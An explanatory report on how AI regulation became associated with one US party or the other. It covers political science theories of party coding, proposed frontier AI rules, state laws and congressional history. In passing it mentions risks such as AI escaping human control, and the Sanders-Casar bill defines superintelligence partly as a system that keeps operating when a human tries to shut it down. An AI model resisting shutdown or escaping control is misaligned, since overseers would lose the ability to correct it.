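# The partisan framing of AI regulation and attempts to change it

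## What does it mean for a policy to belong to one party?

The partisan framing of AI regulation is the habit, among American politicians, journalists and voters, of treating strict AI rules as Democratic policy and light ones as Republican policy. The record in Congress looks contradictory. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a Republican budget bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. But in 2026 Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members of Congress by their public positions for NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, and found nearly 70 percent of the Republicans generally positive toward AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats generally critical.

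Both results can be right, because a recorded vote is different from a politician's attitude. Neither shows what voters think. People use the word "partisan" for all three, so we need to separate these meanings before we can say whether AI regulation has become partisan, or whether a campaign to make it less partisan has worked.

### The vocabulary

Party coding is the common perception that a policy position belongs to one party, whatever the policy contains. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has proposed that AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). California's 2025 law on advanced AI, sponsored by the Democrat Scott Wiener, is based on much the same ideas. A reader who saw the two texts without their sponsors' names would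 struggle to tell which party each came from. A position becomes party-coded because of who people usually see holding it. Companies can become party-coded too. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher two years later, though a company's reputation is only a rough guide to how people see a policy.

Issue ownership is a related but separate idea. Stubager and Slothuus (2013) take their definition from the political scientist John Petrocik, who described it in 1996 as voters' perception that one party is better able than its opponent to "handle" a problem. Voters can know where a party stands on an issue without trusting the party to handle it, and that seems to be roughly the situation with AI. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that voters preferred the Democrats to the Republicans on AI by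 51 to 46 percent, a difference within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a September New York Times/Siena poll that had the Republicans slightly ahead. An Associated Press-NORC poll in October, covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. The polls used different questions, but none shows that either party owns AI.

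An elite cue is a signal from a politician or other prominent partisan that shows followers which position their side holds. In September 2026, the two party leaders in the House of Representatives gave clear cues on AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said of the leading AI companies that "they don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", while Hakeem Jeffries, his Democratic counterpart, called for "decisive congressional action immediately" (WYSO, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). Someone with no view on AI companies could learn from these remarks which way their party leans, but it takes separate evidence to show whether they then adopt that view.

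An advocacy coalition is a lasting alliance of politicians, groups, experts and donors who share beliefs about a policy and work together to advance it. One example is the Leading the Future network, described in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want a single federal law to replace state AI rules, and they back Democrats and Republicans through separate super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates). Agreement alone doesn't make a coalition. For example, Steve Bannon, an adviser to President Trump, and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, both called for limits on AI at the same Washington event in September 2026, but they spoke separately.

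Salience is how much weight people give an issue when they judge politicians or vote. A person can favour strict AI rules for years without those rules ever affecting their vote. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, which Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. That figure is high, but the question combined AI with data centers, the large computing facilities that many communities were opposing because of the electricity and land they use. The share who voted based on rules for the most advanced models may therefore be much smaller.

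Finally, a counter-coded advocate is someone who argues for a position that people associate with the opposing side. The obvious example is Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. Opposition to AI has become increasingly central to his political brand, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. In September 2026, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their joint AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). A Democrat who campaigned to block state AI laws would also qualify. The term would no longer apply to Hawley if people stopped thinking of AI rules as Democratic.

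### Three ways to be partisan

People who call an issue partisan may mean that the two parties' voters disagree, that their politicians disagree, or that their legislators split in roll-call votes. A hypothetical bill requiring safety tests for advanced AI models shows how much these three kinds of division can differ. All the figures below are invented.

| | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Gap |
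|---|---|---|---|
| Voters, on the bill | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| Politicians, on the bill | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Recorded vote, on a narrower bill | 99% | 97% | 2 points |

The issue is clearly partisan among politicians but hardly so among voters, since most voters on each side want the bill. If the parties are equal in size, 70 percent of voters support the bill but only 37.5 percent of politicians do, so it would fail even if every politician voted freely.

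The last row is possible because leaders choose which bills reach the floor. They can hold back a contested bill and bring up a weaker one that almost nobody wants to oppose in public. Party discipline can have the opposite effect, turning a split of 60 to 15 into one of 100 to 0. A roll call therefore reflects the choice on offer and the pressures of the day as well as what members believe. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had championed the ban on state AI laws among his colleagues and then voted to remove it, as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* records. Counting his vote as opposition to the ban would misrepresent his position. Mathur's count comes closer to measuring what politicians think, but it sorts members by their attitude to AI itself, and a senator who is enthusiastic about AI can still want it audited.

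The size of a gap also says little about where the majorities are. Support of 95 percent in one party and 55 in the other makes a gap of 40 points, with a majority in favour on both sides. Support of 52 and 48 percent makes a gap of 4 points, with the two majorities opposed. A headline announcing that the parties are "divided" could describe either. For a real case of a modest gap among voters, Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life. Three years earlier the Republicans had been the more worried party, by 13 points. (Concern is not the same as wanting a law, of course.)

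### What the rules would do

Most of the legislative dispute in this report concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because those models keep changing, legislators need a test that doesn't name products, and they often use the amount of computation used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers only developers who use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

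The mildest of the main proposals is a transparency duty, which requires developers to write and publish a safety framework, with redactions where necessary. The framework sets out which severe harms a developer's models might cause and what the company will do to prevent them. Many bills, including California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also require developers to report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all nine include publication of a safety framework. The American bills reserve the word "catastrophic" for harms above a threshold, which ranges from 50 to 100 deaths, or $1 billion in damage.

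Testing before release provides evidence beyond the company's own plan. The company may run the tests itself, or the law may require outside evaluators. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while legislators in California and New York removed the same requirement from their bills before the governors signed them. At the federal level, outside evaluation remains voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release.

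Under a licensing system, a company would need government approval before it could build or release a powerful model. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023. According to Mehlman and Perault's *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (2024), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, liked the general idea of an AI agency but distrusted "golden ticket" licences for large developers, and warned that companies could capture the agency that issues them. The FRONTIER Act would instead let companies proceed without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

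Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, have proposed a pause that would halt advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Their bill would also bar the release of "superintelligence", which it defines by several abilities, including speeding up AI research and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down.

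These proposals are not all associated with the same party. The FRONTIER Act began with a sponsor from each party, whereas the pause comes from the left of the Democratic coalition. So a speech or a poll question about "AI regulation" could refer to very different policies, and a person might reasonably welcome published safety plans but detest licensing.

Preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject, can loosen or tighten regulation depending on what the federal rule contains. The ban that the Senate removed in 2025 would have held back state AI regulation for ten years. A House bill from the Republican Michael Baumgartner would have done so for five, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Democratic and Republican Lawmakers Introduce Two Opposing AI Bills* (2025). The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors first wrote it, would have stopped states from adding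 new duties in just three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan proposed to turn that clause into "floor preemption", which overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Republicans have typically wanted states to lead on regulation, WYSO notes, yet House Republican leaders have supported broad bans on state AI laws.

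### The case for light rules and the case for strict ones

The argument from competition with China is that the country that leads in AI will gain a military and economic advantage, and that strict American rules risk giving up the lead because they slow American companies but not Chinese ones. A critic interviewed for Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) accepted that the competition is real, but objected that politicians use it to justify preemption, faster construction and other policies that need to be judged on their own merits. The strength of the argument depends on how much a particular rule slows a company down. It is far stronger against a pause than against a requirement to publish a safety plan, which takes little time.

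Opponents of regulation also raise concerns about innovation. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups can, so opponents conclude that new rules would protect the dominant firms. Thresholds like the one in the FRONTIER Act partly address this concern by exempting anyone who doesn't train enormous models, but they don't resolve the worry that lawmakers will later lower them.

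Industry groups mainly argue that state laws conflict. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, so I would not rely on it. Fiefia replies that states are where legislators find out what works, and that even a three-year block is "a lifetime in AI".

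On the other side, the case for strict rules usually starts with the risk that a model could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack, or escaping human control. The people who would be harmed have no say in the company's decision, and competition gives companies reasons to neglect safety, so voluntary promises seem inadequate. Even a deregulatory White House found this argument partly persuasive. After Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, officials briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release, CSIS reports, and then settled for a voluntary scheme. Sceptics answer that talk of remote disasters distracts from present problems.

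Harm to children and workers persuades many people to support AI regulation when the risk of catastrophe does not. Brad Littlejohn, who advises a socially conservative AI policy group, told The American Conservative that AI "is already inflicting clear harms on the children, workers, and communities in its path". But these harms need different remedies from catastrophic risks. Limiting minors' access to chatbots does nothing to prevent biological weapons, and publishing a plan for preventing catastrophe won't save a truck driver's job.

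Both camps cite concentrated power as a reason for their position. Bannon fears a "technofeudalism" in which rich technology companies control ordinary Americans, and wants the state to restrain them. Yet Andreessen's venture capital firm and the Open Markets Institute, a research group hostile to corporate concentration, both warned the UK Parliament that large AI companies could use regulation to entrench themselves. Someone who cares only about dispersing power could support or oppose regulation, depending on whether they think regulators or markets are easier for a big company to dominate.

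Gage sorts the people making these arguments into six factions. The Tech Right wants rapid development under one national law, and the AI Safety faction wants binding rules for frontier companies. AI Populists on the left and MAGA Populists on the right attack the industry's power. The AI Ethics faction and the Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills, stay out of campaign spending. Each party contains several of these factions. The American Conservative describes both skeptics and techno-optimists among Republicans, with most elected Republicans in between but usually siding with the optimists. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes Democrats as torn between compromise and sweeping regulation.

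## How does a new technology policy become attached to a party?

Both parties include people who want strict AI rules and people who don't, so the content of the rules doesn't determine which party they will become attached to. Climate change was once in a similar position. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Republican and Democratic voters held much the same beliefs about it, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*. In Gallup polls, the gap between the parties in the share who worried a great deal about climate change had reached 14 points by 2000 and 49 points by 2017. The scientific consensus became clearer over those years, which should have brought the parties closer together.

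Political scientists offer four main explanations for how a new policy becomes attached to a party. First, the policy may concern an issue on which one party already has a reputation. Second, a party may adopt the policy because groups in its coalition demand it. Voters may also take their position from leaders, either by (third) copying those they like or by (fourth) opposing those they dislike. Several of these can happen at once, but they have different implications for whether a policy can ever lose its party label.

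### Reputations and coalitions

New technologies have no political history, so people judge them by the older issues they seem to resemble, some of which already favour one party. *Trust the Party Line* (Holian, 2006) lists Social Security, environmental protection and national defence among the party-owned issues. Americans have usually trusted Democrats more on Social Security and the environment, and Republicans more on defence.

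Candidates gain when an election centres on problems that voters trust their party to solve. Petrocik's *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* tested this idea on the presidential elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports, the problems voters named as important, and their votes. It found that candidates emphasised different problems and that election results varied with the problems that worried voters at the time.

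An AI rule could acquire a party label in the same way. Suppose a legislator presents software that screens job applicants as a source of racial discrimination. Democrats have a strong reputation on civil rights, so they take up the bill, and Republicans respond with the arguments they already use against civil rights regulation. Eventually, even people who have never read the bill associate it with Democrats. If the legislator had presented the same software as a way for a foreign government to collect data on Americans, the bill would have concerned a subject on which Republicans have the stronger reputation. Petrocik was writing about election campaigns, so his theory may not apply to new technology, but the state laws discussed below offer some evidence that it does.

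In the coalition explanation, which Kathleen Bawn and colleagues present in *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012), an American party is an alliance of interest groups and activists who want particular policies badly enough to work for them. They cooperate to nominate candidates who will deliver those policies. They can pursue policies that most voters would not choose, because most voters don't follow policy closely.

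David Karol, one of Bawn's co-authors, had already shown in *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009) that sitting politicians adapt when the groups in their coalition change. In the early 1970s, for example, it was hard to predict a politician's view of abortion from their party. Religious conservatives then became important to the Republicans and feminist organisations to the Democrats, and ambitious politicians in both parties changed their positions. George H. W. Bush had been sympathetic to abortion rights but opposed them after he became Ronald Reagan's running mate in 1980.

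The early history of the climate dispute fits the coalition explanation quite well. *Climate Change Denial & Skepticism*, a literature review, traces denial to conservative organisations and the energy industry in the mid-20th century, decades before voters divided. With AI, the companies with the most at stake have not aligned with one party, since the Leading the Future network backs candidates from both. The explanation therefore predicts that AI rules are only weakly associated with a party at present. That association would become much stronger if the industry came to depend on one party for protection.

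### Voters who follow and voters who recoil

Voters will give a pollster an opinion on machine learning or telecommunications law, though very few have studied either. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how this happens. The more attention people pay to politics, the more political messages they hear. They accept the messages that fit their loyalties and resist the others, provided they can tell which side a message comes from. They then answer poll questions with whatever considerations come to mind first. When the leaders of both parties agree, the opinions of people who follow politics most closely therefore shift in the same direction. When the leaders disagree, those opinions diverge, while the opinions of people who ignore the news barely change.

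In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz examined whether voters choose leaders who share their views or adopt the views of leaders they already support. He used surveys that interviewed the same people several times. When an issue became prominent in a campaign, few people switched to the candidate who agreed with them. More people adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred.

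Voters follow their leaders more on some issues than on others. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compared climate change and evolution, two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives' exposure to political news was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. Politicians and commentators were arguing about climate change in the news, whereas people presumably get their views on evolution from other sources, such as church or family. Frontier AI is new, technical and remote from most people's experience, so it looks more like climate change in the 1990s than like evolution.

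Party cues may be weaker in ordinary life than in experiments, however. Most experiments show people an artificial statement that a party supports or opposes a policy. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) points out that real news contains more information about the policy and is often vaguer about where the parties stand. Skytte tested the cues in 70 real articles, and most people barely changed their views, according to PoliSciData's short summary, *Real News, Weak Party Cues*. One speech is therefore unlikely to change the views of a party's voters, though small effects could build up over years of coverage.

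People can also form opinions by reacting against politicians they dislike. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that Republican voters became sceptical of climate science largely in reaction to Democrats who endorsed it. Their argument challenges the popular account in Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that conservative think tanks, companies and contrarian scientists misled the public, with help from journalists who gave both sides equal time.

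Deniers appeared in the news less often than we would expect if that account explained public opinion. Merkley and Stecula report in their essay for the Breakthrough Institute that deniers appeared in no more than 25 percent of climate stories between 1984 and 2014. Only 8 percent of articles gave doubts about the science the same weight as the consensus or leaned towards rejecting it.

Democratic politicians appeared in climate stories much more often than Republicans. At times they featured in more than half of the stories, while the Republican share fell below 10 percent. The Democrats' message was also clearer, with 90 to 100 percent of their statements supporting climate science or climate action. During George W. Bush's presidency, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. Republican rhetoric became more hostile under Barack Obama, and during his second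 term over 40 percent of Republican messages opposed either the science or policies to cut emissions.

The most visible messenger on climate change was Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. He featured in more than half of Fox News Channel's climate stories in 2007. Around the film's release, 75 percent of Republicans had an unfavourable opinion of him.

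To test whether such messages changed opinion, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of climate scepticism, with quarterly values from 2001 to 2014 and annual values from 1986. They also used automated analysis of news articles to count the messages from each party. They then tested for Granger causality, which means that one series of numbers helps to forecast another. For example, Democratic messages would "Granger-cause" scepticism if adding this quarter's count of those messages gave a better forecast of next quarter's scepticism than this quarter's scepticism alone.

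According to Big Think, increases in Democratic messages in favour of climate science predicted later increases in Republican scepticism, but changes in opinion did not predict changes in the messages. Republicans' reaction against Democrats was also much more evident than any effect from their own party's leaders.

That is still only evidence about timing. A fight in Congress over a climate bill could separately prompt Democrats to talk about the climate and conservative commentators to attack the science. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress between 1996 and 2015, found that news stories and outside events affect the climate agenda in Congress, so a common cause like this is quite plausible.

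Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment with about 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants saw a statement about the scientific consensus together with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse the science reported more sceptical attitudes. This is better evidence of cause, but it measures an immediate reaction, and the participants were not a random sample of the country. It also concerns belief in a scientific finding, and opinions of a proposed law may respond differently.

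The Breakthrough Institute's *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?* quotes a reply to the essay from George Marshall, a writer on climate communication. Marshall argued that deniers tell better stories than scientists do, and that a confident performer will beat a nervous expert who can't speak without caveats. If he is right, counting articles understates the deniers' influence.

I think both sides can be partly right. Merkley and Stecula accept that the denial campaign may have had an important influence on Republican officeholders. Industry and think tanks could have discouraged Republican politicians from supporting climate action, leaving Democrats as the main political voices on the subject, and Republican voters could then have reacted against Democrats. Coalition groups would then explain the politicians' behaviour, and recoil much of the voters'.

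### What happened when states first regulated AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from state legislatures before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators and studied four AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They examined four possible triggers of a party split: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, which stakeholders take part, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

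The survey is small. Starting in December 2021, the researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2 percent, although the replies came from 44 states. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. Offices that answered a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than those that did not.

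About 65 percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When they had to choose between two views, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that the risks would be easy to address.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Fifty-three percent of Republicans wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formally regulating them, and 8 percent preferred to let companies regulate themselves. The sample's party shares imply that it included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if they were a random sample, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 45 points,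 so the survey is decent evidence of a gap but not of its size.

The partisan gap among legislators also depended on where AI would be used. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For self-driving cars, the figures were 28 and 31 percent. Issue ownership would predict this difference, because the parties already disagreed about policing but not about self-driving cars.

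Idaho's 2019 law dealt with pretrial risk assessment, which uses software to help decide whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and an early version required proof that these tools were free of bias. Supporters warned of racial bias, but Representative Hartgen disputed that the tools considered race or nationality. A representative of Idaho's criminal defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", arguing that the bail system was already unfair and that the bill would delay its reform.

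Chaney and his allies changed their argument. They now said that nobody could see how much weight the software gave each factor, whether or not the tools were biased. The bill narrowly passed committee, and legislators then removed the requirement to prove freedom from bias. The amended bill still gave the public a right to inspect the tools' documents and data, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

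It's hard to say how much changing the argument from race to transparency would have achieved by itself. The amendment also removed a test that legislators doubted anyone could carry out. The bill had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, who would lose business if courts used software to release more people without bail. Its director was central to drafting the bill and testified for it. The American Civil Liberties Union also won over some sceptics with testimony recalling a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

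Bipartisan support for regulating AI can weaken when legislators add requirements, as it did in Illinois. In 2019 the state required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Legislators from both parties supported the bill, and one Republican, Representative Davidsmeyer, approvingly called it a "personal protection bill". Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person. A small bloc of Republicans voted against the amendment, even though it contained no enforcement provisions and a fellow Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water".

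Colorado is the most useful comparison because it passed two AI laws a year apart, with different results. The 2021 law required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination and report what they found. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

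The 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools, set interim rules and created a group to work out permanent ones. This time six academics gave evidence, all in favour of restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from the Security Industry Association and one from Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software. A representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause on buying more of the technology, so the police were not united against the bill. Republicans split, and some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted for this one.

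The facial recognition law was stricter than the insurance law, but the insurance law drew the party-line vote, so strict rules alone don't explain the split. Jacobson and colleagues point to the academic witnesses, the weak and isolated industry opposition, and the combination of schools with policing, which moved the debate away from the usual arguments about crime. Another likely reason is that the facial recognition law restricted government, while the insurance law restricted private business. The four cases suggest these explanations but differ in too many ways to show which is correct.

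The study calls the sponsors' approach "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and experts who regularly deal with a subject, along with their usual ideas about its problems and solutions. Campaigners have long practised venue shopping, seeking the court, agency or committee most likely to help them. In subsystem shopping, they instead choose which subject their proposal is treated as part of. Idaho's sponsors presented their bill as a measure on government use of AI, and so avoided some of the existing fight over criminal justice. This is easiest while a technology is new, because people have not yet agreed which subject it belongs to.

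Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Republican might vote for a duty to notify job applicants because it implicitly approves the use of AI in hiring and may prevent stronger rules. A Democrat might vote for the same duty because nothing else can pass, or because it is a first step towards tougher rules. Their disagreement becomes visible only when someone proposes the next step, as happened in Illinois. The same could be true of frontier AI. All nine sets of rules in the CSIS comparison require companies to publish a safety framework, but that is little evidence that their supporters would also accept outside testing or a licence.

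Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, which probably makes cooperation look more common than it was. They acknowledge that they could not observe any bills that died because the parties divided over them. They also report that opportunities for cooperation have narrowed since 2022, as lobbying has become better coordinated and legislators have moved on to more demanding rules.

### Net neutrality: a party split without the voters

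Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging websites for faster delivery. It had both conservative and liberal supporters in 2006, when the Christian Coalition campaigned for it alongside the liberal group MoveOn. After President Obama called for strict rules in November 2014, Republican Senator Ted Cruz described net neutrality as "Obamacare for the Internet".

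The Federal Communications Commission adopted strict net neutrality rules in 2015 by three votes to two and repealed them in 2017 by the same margin. Both votes split along party lines. In 2018 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to overturn the repeal, but only three Republicans joined the Democrats, and the House never voted on it.

Voters didn't divide in the same way. In December 2017 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that 83 percent of voters opposed the repeal, including 75 percent of Republicans and 89 percent of Democrats. The survey explained the issue and presented arguments from both sides before asking for an opinion, so it measured what people thought after considering an issue that was probably new to many of them.

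On this evidence, Washington divided by party while most voters of both parties agreed. Zaller's theory is consistent with this, since people who never hear a cue can't follow it or react against it. The coalition explanation accounts for the split in Washington. Telephone and cable companies cared a great deal about the rules, and Republican politicians could oppose the rules with little risk of losing votes because hardly anyone voted on the issue. Persuading more Republican voters would not have helped much, because most of them already agreed.

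### Which of these processes can run backwards?

A label that comes from voters following their leaders should be the easiest to reverse, because the leaders can change their minds. Something like this happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Breakthrough Institute essay. Many Republican leaders first dismissed the virus, then changed their position as the situation worsened, and Republican opinion shifted with them. But the parties' messages later diverged again, and so did their voters, which suggests that this kind of reversal can also be undone.

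Recoil is harder to undo, because the prominent Democrats whose support turns Republicans against a policy have every reason to keep speaking up for it. The more attention a Democratic champion draws to the cause, the more Republicans may come to dislike it. Merkley and Stecula recommend amplifying Republicans who support climate action, and think the divide can be reversed, though with difficulty. By their own figures, Democratic politicians appear in half of the stories and Republican politicians in fewer than a tenth, so a few dissenting Republicans would probably struggle to be heard.

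Issue ownership could keep a policy attached to one party or allow that attachment to change. Party reputations last for decades, so a policy that has become part of the argument over civil rights or the size of government will probably remain part of it. Before that happens, sponsors may be able to connect the policy to an issue on which it has more support, as Chaney did in Idaho. Events can also change which party voters trust. Petrocik (2003), in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, notes that no party automatically owns performance issues such as the economy or national security, because voters judge parties on these issues partly by recent successes and failures. A serious AI accident might therefore damage whichever party was in power, whatever its previous reputation.

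If a policy's party label comes from a coalition, persuading voters is unlikely to remove it, as net neutrality suggests. The party's position will last as long as the groups behind it remain important and keep making the same demand. But it can change quickly when a group leaves, changes its mind or faces a rival inside the party. Karol's work implies that politicians will then find reasons to change their positions. On this view, a conservative advocate of AI rules matters most if they represent an organisation that Republicans need.

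All this assumes that parties lead and voters respond, but some political scientists think voters influence parties at least as much. Saunders (2026), in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, contrasts two accounts of how American parties realigned after the 1960s. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued that party leaders took opposing positions on race and voters followed. Saunders and Alan Abramowitz argued that voters already had fairly consistent views and moved to the party that matched them once the parties had made their differences clear.

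If the first account applies to AI, party leaders will be able to define the issue as they choose. If the second does, people's existing attitudes to technology, regulation and jobs will decide which side they take, and leaders will have much less power to change the issue's partisan label. Saunders favours the second account, but notes that AI divides the leaders and donors within each party and ranks well below inflation and healthcare among voters' priorities. Until the parties offer a clearer choice and more people care about the issue, voters have little reason to choose a party based on their views on AI.

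## How did AI regulation come to divide Republicans and Democrats in Washington?

Democrats and Republicans in Congress at first cooperated on AI. The House has had an AI caucus, an informal group of interested members, since 2017 and the Senate since 2019, each led jointly by a Democrat and a Republican. When Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, arrived in the House in 2023, he asked Nancy Pelosi, the outgoing Speaker, what she still hoped to accomplish. He told NOTUS in 2026 that she had called AI the most important issue Congress would face. Much of the bipartisanship, he said, had since "ground to a halt".

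### What the parties agreed on in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" at which technology executives and others briefed senators. In 2024 his bipartisan working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

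In the House, the two party leaders, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, launched a task force in February 2024 (DLA Piper, *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework*, 2024). Its 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Ted Lieu, published a 253-page report that December. Lawfare counted 66 findings and 85 recommendations, while Iyer and Hendrix's *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024) gives 89 recommendations. Don Beyer, one of the Democrats, told NOTUS that all 24 members had signed on to the ideas and that it was "a really fun experience".

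The parties did agree, but on recommendations that committed nobody to a vote, and business had little reason to object to those in the House report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) welcomed the report because it closely matched the Chamber's own preference for rules written sector by sector. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), two long-standing advocates of AI rules, write in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate report contained little about guardrails. This agreement looks like the pseudo-consensus that Jacobson and colleagues found in the states, where the parties agreed until somebody proposed a demanding rule.

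Some of the more demanding bills had sponsors from both parties. These covered deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk systems and personal data, and all of them failed. Schumer said Senate Republicans had walked away from the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg think Schumer's closed-door process was partly to blame, because neither the press nor the public learned what the proposals were for. They may be right, but net neutrality was debated publicly for years and had the support of large majorities of both parties' voters, and Congress still didn't restore it.

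In May 2024, it was still reasonable to think that AI regulation would mainly divide each party internally. Mehlman and Perault pointed to Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator, and the Republican John Thune, who had never agreed about app stores or online news but wrote an AI accountability bill together. Michael Bennet, another Democratic senator, wanted a new federal agency for AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft had suggested similar ideas. Obernolte and the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren preferred to give existing agencies more resources instead.

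### Biden's order and "woke AI"

While Congress deliberated, President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Executive orders direct federal agencies and don't need a vote in Congress. This one required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The FRONTIER Act later adopted the same threshold. The order also told agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and criminal justice.

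About a month later, at a rally in Iowa, Donald Trump promised to cancel the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans also promised to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked it soon after he returned to office.

Some Republicans attacked the reporting duty as red tape. But the phrase in the platform refers to a different complaint, that Democrats and technology companies were building progressive politics into AI, or "woke AI" for short. The best-known example came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini model produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from the Nazi era and the company had to switch the feature off.

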